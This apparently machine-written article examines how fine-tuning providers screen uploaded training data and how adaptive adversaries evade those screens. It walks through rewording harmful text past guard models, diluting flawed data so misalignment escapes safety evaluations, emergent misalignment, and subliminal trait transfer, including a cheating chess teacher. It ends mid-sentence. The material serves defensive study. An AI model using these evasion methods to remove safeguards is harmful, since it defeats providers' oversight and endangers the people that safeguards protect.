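# Screening uploaded fine-tuning data against adversaries who adapt

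## Fine-tuning services and the checks on uploaded data

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model a little further on a small set of examples, so that it does one kind of work better or writes in a particular style. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the desired response. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring the model's responses closer to those in the examples. In a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads the examples, the provider trains its hosted model on them using its own machines, and the customer uses the resulting model over the internet without receiving the weights.

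Most customers want ordinary things from a fine-tuning service, such as a fixed output format or a translator that knows the company's jargon. But fine-tuning can also weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and a few customers may want to do this. Providers therefore run screens, which are automatic checks that decide whether a dataset may be used for training or whether the resulting model may be put into service. The hard case is an adaptive adversary, who learns something about the screen and changes the data in response. Spam and malware filters have faced such adversaries for decades, so their history is useful to anyone who runs a fine-tuning service.

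### From upload to use

A fine-tuning job needs very little data. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives the minimum as ten examples. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples and advises customers to start with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the examples as a text file and picks a base model to train. The job also has a few settings. OpenAI's sample job record lists the number of passes over the data, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how large each update is. The sample job made ten passes, covered 1,700 tokens, or word fragments, in all, and took about fifteen minutes. It returned an identifier that the customer could use in requests in place of the base model's name.

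Providers that screen fine-tuning data do so after upload and before training. The usual tool is a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of harmful content. *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, from Microsoft, describes the screen Microsoft uses for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. The service checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and is not charged. OpenAI is more lenient with images. According to its *Vision fine-tuning*, it scans them before training, removes those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, and trains on the rest.

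A data screen can stop a file of openly harmful answers before any harmful model exists, which is a major advantage. But because screening happens before training, it is based only on the data and not on how the file changes the model.

Training then takes minutes or hours. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft describes a safety check during training, but both check the finished model. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks deployment if too many examples fail in any category. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and checks for the same four harms it looks for in the training data. If the model produces harmful output too often, the customer cannot deploy it and again pays nothing.

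This safety evaluation tests the model's behaviour, so its result doesn't depend on how innocent the data looked. However, it finds only the behaviour that its test prompts bring out. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes fine-tuned models that behave normally except when an input meets a particular condition. If no test prompt meets that condition, the evaluation will miss the abnormal behaviour.

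The last check is monitoring the model in use. The provider runs the model on the customer's behalf, so every prompt and answer passes through its systems. OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously runs automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitors usage. Microsoft screens prompts and outputs in real time for models that it hosts in its serverless service, provided that content filtering is on. Monitoring is the only stage that gives the provider evidence of what the customer does with the model. A real-time filter may stop a single answer, but a pattern of misuse emerges only after the model has been in use for a while.

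### The adversary and the honest customer

Li and colleagues sort attackers on fine-tuning by their access. Some slip bad examples into data that other people will train on, some edit a model's weights directly, and some publish doctored add-ons for others to download. The attacker who matters for a fine-tuning service is a customer who can only upload data and observe the model's outputs. This attack can work without anyone else making a mistake.

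The adversary controls every example in the dataset, the choice of base model and a few training settings, but has no access to the model's weights or the provider's test prompts. The adversary wants a model that helps competently with tasks the provider forbids, so a dataset that passes every screen but teaches the model nothing is also a failure. Much of the later argument about the trade-offs of evasion depends on this point.

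Even without inside knowledge, an adversary learns a little from each attempt, because a job either passes or fails, and on failure both OpenAI and Microsoft name the categories responsible. Honest customers need the same information to repair a rejected file, and OpenAI presents the category results as a help in deciding what to retrain.

The provider has several advantages over the attacker. It has the complete dataset, the model before and after training, and the usage records, and it can close the account. Few defenders in computer security have so much time to inspect an attacker's materials, though providers may not use all of these advantages.

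Customers can also cause harm without meaning to. In tests by Li and colleagues, benign examples could compromise the safety of models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A data screen that looks for harmful content has nothing to flag in such a file, so the damage would show up only in a test of the trained model.

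An honest customer will usually welcome a warning that the evaluation failed and add or change some data, while an adversary will use the warning to refine the attack. The provider may be unable to tell them apart at the first failed evaluation, and a policy that suits one will suit the other badly.

### Two error rates

A screen can fail by letting an adversary through or by blocking a legitimate user, and each kind of failure has its own measure. As a made-up example, suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs in a month and 50 are adversarial.

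| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial jobs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate jobs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All jobs | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial jobs that the screen flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs that it flags, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Because legitimate jobs are far more numerous, only 40 of the 239 flagged jobs, about one in six, come from an adversary. A provider that blocks every flagged job therefore blocks about five legitimate jobs for every adversarial one.

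Both rates can also refer to single examples instead of whole jobs, and it is easy to be misled when moving from one to the other. Take a moderation classifier that wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, which would be very good, and give it a clean dataset of 1,000 examples. If its errors are independent of each other, the chance that it flags at least one example is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

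A provider that rejected every file with a flagged example would therefore reject most clean files of this size. In practice it has to allow some leeway, whether by ignoring mild content, as Microsoft does with its severity level, or by accepting a certain number of flags. Adversaries get the same leeway as honest customers.

An honest customer whose fine-tuned model turns out harmful fits these definitions a little awkwardly. If the safety evaluation blocks a model that has lost its refusals, the flag is correct, though the customer may feel wronged. It would be a false positive only if the model were safe.

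A detection rate is also specific to the adversarial items used to measure it. An 80% rate on a fixed collection of harmful datasets is weak evidence of how well the check will work against a customer who has had two jobs rejected and is preparing a third.

### What the providers publish

OpenAI gives the fullest account of what it tests for after training. Its 13 categories include hate, harassment with threats, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts, sexual content involving minors, propaganda and sensitive data. OpenAI does not give the thresholds or the number of test prompts. Its guide describes no screening of text before training, but the company evidently does some, since customers have complained that it rejected their training files as unsafe, and some say their files were rejected wrongly.

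Microsoft describes both a data screen and a model evaluation in an undated page that covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Its list of harms is shorter than OpenAI's. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the page does not give their values. Microsoft says it does not store training data for the evaluation and keeps only the final verdict on whether the model is deployable. This is good for customers' privacy, but it probably makes it harder for an investigator to compare a rejected file with the next one from the same account. Microsoft may have other records that would help.

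These documents show that a screen exists and roughly what it checks for, but neither company states a detection rate or a false positive rate.

Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning to business customers in May 2026, according to the technology writer Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. Google offered it for its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes monitoring Bedrock models while they are in use. Classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence to prompts and outputs, and AWS uses the scores to look for patterns. AWS says only that it "may" run the classifiers on the models it hosts, and that this "may include" fine-tuned ones. It describes the process as fully automated, with no human review, but in another version of the documentation,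 *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it allows itself to store or review prompts and outputs in limited circumstances.

AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises businesses that give their staff access to fine-tuning to make sure there are alerts for risks in the training files, such as sensitive information or jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). These alerts protect a business from its own bad data, but they do nothing about a customer, whether a company or an individual, who is the adversary.

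Tinker, a newer service from Thinking Machines Lab, opened to general use on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). It trains open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a relatively small set of added ones. Customers can supply their own training loops and loss functions (the formulas that define what training rewards) as well as their own data, so an adversary on Tinker controls more than the data and a few settings.

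Thinking Machines Lab commits itself to little checking of uploaded data. Its *Service Terms of Use* (January 2026) give it the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by automated or manual review. The terms make customers responsible for their datasets and describe no particular screen. For the company's own models, its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (July 2026) also forbids customers from removing a model's safeguards in order to produce prohibited content. This rule gives the company grounds to act against an adversary once it has found one.

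Thinking Machines Lab also promises in its terms not to use customers' content to develop or improve its technologies. Read literally, this would stop the company from retraining a moderation classifier on uploaded files, which are the most recent examples it could get. In 2024, OpenAI similarly promised never to use customers' fine-tuning data to train other models.

Tinker also fits the threat model poorly in one respect. Under its terms, Thinking Machines Lab can offer customers the weights of certain open models for download, including any changes made by the customer's training. Once a customer has the weights, the company can no longer monitor their use or revoke access. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as more open to misuse than ordinary access to a model, but safer than releasing the weights, because the provider can monitor usage, maintain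 guardrails and cut a customer off.

The same essay reports an experiment in which the company fine-tuned its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to open models that anyone could already download. If that is right, an adversary who got past every check on Inkling would gain little. Screening matters far more for a closed model that is much more capable.

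### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is meanwhile ending self-serve fine-tuning, according to its deprecations page. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers and stopped organisations that had never run fine-tuning from creating new fine-tuning jobs. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers lose the ability to create new jobs on 6 January 2027.

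Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and all their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last possible day will be usable for about a week. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and several older models.

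The deprecations page gives no reason for any of this, but OpenAI gave one in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. The company wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. The quoted explanation does not mention safety.

Fine-tuning continues elsewhere. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI systems, told developers that a small group of firms now trains models more than ever, with their own teams and hardware, while everyone else has moved on to prompts and tools. Sawers notes that anyone willing to work with open models can still fine-tune them with LoRA. People who do so on their own machines upload nothing to a provider, so no provider screens their data.

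## Classifying each training example

The simplest way to screen a fine-tuning file is to run a moderation classifier on every example and act on the results. This is example-level detection, in which the classifier judges each example independently of the rest of the file.

A harmful file can pass such a screen in three ways. The classifier may score plainly harmful text too low, the adversary may obscure the text's meaning, or each example may be harmless on its own. A better classifier helps a lot with plainly harmful text and somewhat with obscured text. It cannot help when each example is harmless on its own, because classifying each one as harmless is correct.

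### From text to verdict

OpenAI offers its moderation model, omni-moderation, to developers for free. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model takes in text or an image and returns a score for each of 13 categories, such as harassment, violence and advice on illicit acts. These categories overlap with the 13 in which OpenAI tests fine-tuned models, but the two lists are not identical. Each category has a threshold that turns its score into a yes or a no. If a text scores 0.6 for violence and the threshold is 0.5, the model flags the text for violence and also sets an overall flag.

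The provider still needs a rule for flagged examples. It can drop them and train on the rest, or it can reject the file. Microsoft fails the whole job. OpenAI evidently tolerates a few violations in text files, since customers in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* quote an error message about "too many examples" that violate its policies. For images, an OpenAI employee wrote in wguo6358's forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* that the system skips some examples, while outright violations block the entire file.

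The scores depend on what people labelled as harmful when they built the classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an earlier version. OpenAI first wrote detailed definitions with levels of severity. For instance, it divided violence into extremely graphic violence, threats or support for violence, and neutral depictions, which do not count as undesired. Annotators then labelled texts according to these definitions.

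Finding enough harmful text to label was difficult. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about four involving self-harm and two containing hateful threats. Markov and colleagues therefore used the current classifier to choose what to label next. They took some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling. For the rarest categories, they also had a language model write examples.

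A classifier trained this way can rely too heavily on particular phrases. Of 21 training examples that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the classifier may have learned from them to label the phrase alone as hate. Markov and colleagues searched for such phrases and added training data to correct the classifier's reliance on them. A classifier with this problem will miss harmful text that is worded in unfamiliar ways and flag harmless text that happens to contain a phrase it has learned. Later studies have found both errors.

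### Precision, recall and OpenAI's figures

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. In the made-up month of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs above, recall was 80% but precision was only 17%.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so one pair of figures describes only one setting. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers all settings. A common way to compute it is to sort the texts from the highest score to the lowest, go down the list, and note the precision so far at each harmful text. The average of those values is the AUPRC. Suppose that three of ten texts are harmful and that they rank first, second and fifth. Then

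$$\text{AUPRC} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{5}\right) \approx 0.87.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking of a large collection scores about the share of harmful texts in it, so a high score is harder to reach in a rare category. OpenAI gives these figures for omni-moderation on text:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
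| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Illicit advice | 0.747 |
| Illicit advice involving violence or weapons | 0.725 |
| Hate with threats | 0.711 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Harassment with threats | 0.637 |

The two categories for illicit advice and the one for self-harm instructions are closest to what an adversary wants from a fine-tuned model, and all three are in the lower half of the table. Some of the gap may be due to harmful texts being rarer in these categories, but OpenAI does not give the share of harmful texts in each category. It also does not give the thresholds, so nobody outside the company can turn 0.747 into a detection rate. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024.

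A good AUPRC does not guarantee good results at the threshold in use. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares several guard models, which are moderation classifiers built from language models. Qwen3Guard had the best AUPRC, at 94.06 out of 100, against 92.66 for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. But at their fixed thresholds, LLaDA-Guard had the higher F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 84.91 against 82.75. The F1 comparison is more informative for a provider, which has to screen data at a particular threshold.

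### Plainly harmful text that scores too low

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested five moderation methods on 1,500 harmful questions with answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a moderator, filtered out the most, with 1,108 (74%). The guard model WildGuard filtered out 1,075 (72%). Llama Guard 2 filtered out 860 (57%), ShieldGemma 771 (51%) and OpenAI's moderation tool 602 (40%).

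All 1,500 items were harmful, so these counts don't measure false positives. BeaverTails labels each question together with its answer, so if the methods judged the questions alone, some of the misses may be mild questions with harmful answers.

Yang and colleagues then added the 392 harmful examples that GPT-4o missed to five ordinary training sets, fine-tuned five small open models on each, and asked every resulting model 700 harmful questions. Averaged over the 25 combinations, models trained on the ordinary data alone answered 5% of the questions. Adding the 392 missed examples raised this to 31%, and adding all 1,500 harmful examples raised it to 57%. The filter removed 74% of the harmful examples but prevented only half of the increase in harmful answers, so a provider cannot assume that the detection rate equals the reduction in harm. The effect also varied by model. Filtering lowered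 the average for Llama 2 7B from 55% to 12%, but for Mistral 7B only from 55% to 49%. Newer and larger models may react differently.

Newer classifiers catch more. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests. They also tested 23 of the systems on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless responses, each paired with its request, which is closer to the form of fine-tuning data. These are some of the results, in percent:

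| System | Detection rate, requests | False positive rate, requests | Detection rate, responses | False positive rate, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict mode) | 94.9 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard | 92.5 | 0.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 74.1 | 2.3 | 69.9 | 0.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4 | 2.0 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
| Azure text analysis | 52.9 | 1.7 | not tested | not tested |
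| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |

The Azure figures come from a single run, while the others are averages of several runs. OpenAI and Microsoft may screen training files with different tools from the ones they offer publicly.

Some misses come from gaps in the list of categories. Omni-moderation flagged 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about scams, fraud and manipulation, for which OpenAI has no separate category. Azure's tool flagged 90% of hate speech but only 7% of requests about cyber attacks, which are not among Microsoft's four categories of harm. A provider can fix such gaps by adding categories and labelling examples for them.

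The best scores in the table are probably too high, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. *ExpGuard* (2026) provides a harder test, using texts from specialised fields and with each guard model's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts. WildGuard caught 67% of harmful prompts and 64% of harmful responses, and Llama Guard 3 caught 36% and 48%. When WildGuard's threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless texts, it caught 78% and 82%.

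The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of classifier. Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", which its user can treat as harmful (strict mode) or let pass (loose mode). Waibl and colleagues used strict mode and caught 94.9% of harmful requests with no false positives. Loose mode would have caught 82.3%. But when Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both modes on a wider set of benchmarks in *REALGUARD*, the F1 score on requests was lower in strict mode (76.5) than in loose mode (83.7). Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its recall cannot be lower. The lower score must come from false positives on harmless requests that were less clear-cut than those in the first test.

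Liu and colleagues also trained their own guard model, which reasons through intermediate steps before giving a verdict. It had the best average F1 score in their tests, just under 85, but Qwen3Guard in loose mode was less than half a point behind. The best classifiers seem to be improving fairly slowly on these benchmarks, and most of the available gain comes from replacing a weak classifier with a good one.

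This replacement is cheap. A data screen can take minutes because it doesn't have to keep up with a conversation, as a real-time filter does. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, suggests using a slower and more accurate classifier for such offline work. At the costs Waibl and colleagues measured, checking 10,000 requests with their responses would cost about 11 cents in computing with Qwen3Guard in large batches, or $9.50 with GPT-5.2. Long training examples would cost more, but hardly enough to matter to a provider.

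Even good classifiers disagree about what is harmful. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measures the agreement between guard models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.30 with Qwen3Guard and 0.34 with MD-Judge. Llama Guard's categories follow Meta's usage policy and give heavy weight to privacy and intellectual property. A provider that uses someone else's classifier therefore also adopts its makers' policy, and some of the classifier's "misses" will be texts that they never meant to forbid.

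### Harmful text in other words

A classifier may flag one text and pass another that means the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often this happens with six guard models. They had a language model rephrase a set of responses, kept the versions that preserved the meaning, and compared the scores. Of the responses that a guard model confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the model, had at least one rephrasing that the same model scored as safe. Fewer than 1% of confidently safe responses had a rephrasing scored as unsafe.

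These figures exaggerate the problem a little, since one flip among several rephrasings is enough to count. Judging by the percentages, few responses seem to have fallen into the confidently unsafe group. But the rephrasings were ordinary ones, not attempts to defeat the classifiers, and an adaptive adversary has more reason to look for wordings that do.

Commercial classifiers have the same weakness. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four of them, including an older OpenAI moderation model, on online comments reworded automatically in two ways. The lighter rewording, which altered one sentence, changed few verdicts. The heavier rewording changed most unsafe verdicts to safe for three of the four classifiers. The OpenAI model flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before.

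Rewording can remove harm as well as hide it. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 reworded comments by hand and found that 35 had become harmless, including 16 of the 100 from Reddit. Some of the verdicts therefore changed because the comment was no longer harmful, but far from all did.

Pinneri and Louizos reduced the problem by training the guard models to give all versions of a response the same score. They used a cautious target so that the models would not simply learn to call everything safe. For the larger Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, the average flip rate fell from 28% to 9%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 80.8% to 82.9%. The gains carried over only partly to writing styles absent from the training. On those styles, Llama Guard flipped fewer of its confidently unsafe verdicts (37%, down from 58%), but Granite Guardian flipped more of its confidently safe ones (27%, up from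 19%).

A better classifier can find harmful examples that have been disguised by ordinary rewording, because a competent reader can still see the harmful meaning. When the meaning depends on something outside the example, even a very good classifier lacks the information it needs if it judges each example alone.

### Examples that are harmless alone

Some datasets teach a model harmful behaviour through examples that are each harmless. A moderation classifier is correct to pass each example, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would let the dataset through.

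*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that omni-moderation, a moderation classifier, flagged nothing in most of the researchers' attack datasets. Because omni-moderation also misses openly harmful text, zero flags do not prove that every example was harmless. The researchers built the datasets with the most flags from a public collection of ordinary conversations, in which the tool flagged 10.75% of the examples. None of the flagged examples was adversarial, and one was a musing on the nature of death. A strict screen might have rejected these datasets, but it would also have rejected an honest customer's copy of the same collection.

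### Honest customers with rejected files

Most of the public evidence on false positives in real training files consists of complaints on developer forums. These anecdotes do not show how often false positives occur. They come from people who ran into trouble, and outsiders cannot inspect their files.

Customers often complain that a file passed OpenAI's public moderation tool but failed the fine-tuning screen. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer reports removing 17 flagged examples out of 900, but OpenAI still rejected the rest. Customers report similar rejections in *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* and *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes the same problem on Azure after cleaning the data with OpenAI's tool.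 OpenAI's support staff had recommended the tool for this purpose.

One possible explanation is that OpenAI uses a different classifier or stricter thresholds for training files. It uses "an internal version" of the public tool for ChatGPT and its other consumer services, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A file may also have been rejected for a reason other than flagged examples, since the error message mentions attempts to create outputs that violate OpenAI's policies. Some of the rejections may also have been correct.

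Reports of rejected files repeatedly involve political text. An academic training a model to classify political discourse had a file rejected, then got the same error with a public benchmark of political tweets from 2018. This is one of the more useful reports because others can examine the benchmark. The academic suspected that the screen was too strict about political content or offensive language, both of which appeared in the tweets.

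Surface cues could produce this sort of error. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a test with harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged more of the prompts as the number of these words increased, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. A better classifier can reduce such false positives as well as misses.

The OpenAI employee who answered wguo6358 admitted that the company's systems "can incorrectly block images". OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* presents some false positives as a tradeoff made so that fewer harmful outputs are missed, though it concerns generated text in the company's testing tool. Customers misjudge their files too. After complaining that the screen had flagged most of a set of industrial photographs, wguo6358 found human faces in them, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

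Screening can block customers who want to train a safety classifier, because they need harmful text. Ayala (2025) writes in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* that Azure rejected a training job over violent content that was essential to the classifier. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but this permission did not cover the training check. An OpenAI customer complains that the newer screen makes fine-tuning on moderation examples "effectively impossible".

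In these cases the screen may be right to label the training data violent or hateful, and a more accurate classifier would flag it more reliably. The job is legitimate because of its purpose, which the provider has to establish in some other way. OpenAI does this for images of people, which it allows only for customers at a high enough "trust tier". A similar exception for safety classifiers would spare honest customers a lot of trouble, but it would also make a trusted account more valuable to an adversary.

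## Judging the dataset as a whole

When every example in a file is harmless alone, the only evidence against the file is in how the examples fit together. Dataset-level detection therefore judges many examples at once. Researchers have found two ways a model can learn something bad from examples that would pass most reviews, and both help explain what a dataset-level test has to detect.

### Emergent misalignment

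In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The users did not ask for flawed code, and the assistant did not mention the flaws. The trained model wrote insecure code, but it also became malicious on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour much more widely.

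The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing the results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, which is the fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One had the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. A classifier that read only the answers could not distinguish the educational dataset from the harmful one, because their answers are identical.

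Dubiński and colleagues later found that training on the educational control can also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on it again showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were worded to resemble the training data. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% to 0.4% of answers misaligned.

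A moderation classifier would find little to flag in the insecure code, since programming flaws belong to none of its categories. A security scanner would find many of the flaws, so the individual examples are not strictly harmless. But honest programmers write insecure code too, and a provider that rejected every file containing a flaw would lose many customers. Honest programmers do not produce 6,000 flawed answers in a row, so the proportion of flawed answers is suspicious, but it can't be seen from any single example.

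In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much of a dataset has to be bad before training on it makes a model misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned in every field, and training on the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot in screening. When they mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad.

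Those proportions would be easy to detect, but nobody should treat them as safe limits. When only 5% of the answers were bad, the model still scored zero on the misalignment test, but an internal feature that is normally active on toxic speech by unpleasant characters became more active. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data instead. Even with 90% insecure code, their GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. But on questions that resembled the training data, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code. Mixing in harmless data can therefore hide misalignment from a standard safety evaluation without removing it.

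Emergent misalignment is also less reliable than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned the task, and stopping early often prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes a lot when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

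An adversary who wants competent help with forbidden tasks gains little from a model that is occasionally malicious about something else. The result matters to providers mainly because it shows that a dataset can do much more harm than a reader would guess from its examples.

### Subliminal learning

The second, stranger result comes from Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the design and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for instance, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies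 and ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

In one series with wolves as the favourite animal, a Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training on 10,000 number lists and in 50% after. A person who read every list would have found no mention of wolves.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some transfer. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs under a squared-error loss, its first update points approximately in the direction

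$$d \approx F\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[J^{\top}J\right],$$

where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes, and the average runs over the training data. The overlap between the student's update and the teacher's change is then

$$\Delta^{\top}d \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\right] \ge 0.$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, so to this approximation the first step either moves the student in the teacher's direction or is neutral, whatever the data is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, and the version here follows *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). It holds for small steps and does not predict how far the student will move.

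The argument applies only to models that share a starting point, and in most experiments the effect also appears only between such models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls that Cloud and colleagues studied passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

*Beyond Owls* extends the result from favourite animals to skills and cheating. In one experiment, the researchers trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved from 27% to 44% at letter counting. A control student, trained on the untouched base model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 27%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game and the student was trained only on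 its number lists. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the base model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait.

The chess students had the advantage of training on the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, while an uploaded text file contains only the tokens the teacher chose. The letter-counting result needed only text, so it is the better guide to what could happen in an ordinary fine-tuning service.

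Cloud and colleagues found the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, so it is not limited to small open models. But Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and mostly faded when the instructions to the model differed between training and testing. With the wolf model, the 50% fell to 13% or 20%. An adversary would also need a misaligned teacher built on the provider's own base model, and anyone who has one already has much of what they wanted. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* also treats this as one of the less likely attacks.

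### The limit on judging one example at a time

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking data can teach a model harmful behaviour. A screen that judges one example at a time is therefore limited in principle.

This conclusion depends on some assumptions. The screen must give each example a verdict without looking at the others, and the adversary's examples must each be of a kind that honest customers also upload. The provider must be unwilling to flag that kind of example in everybody's data. Finally, the model must be able to learn from the combination what none of the examples states. If single adversarial examples are distributed just like honest ones, then for any such screen

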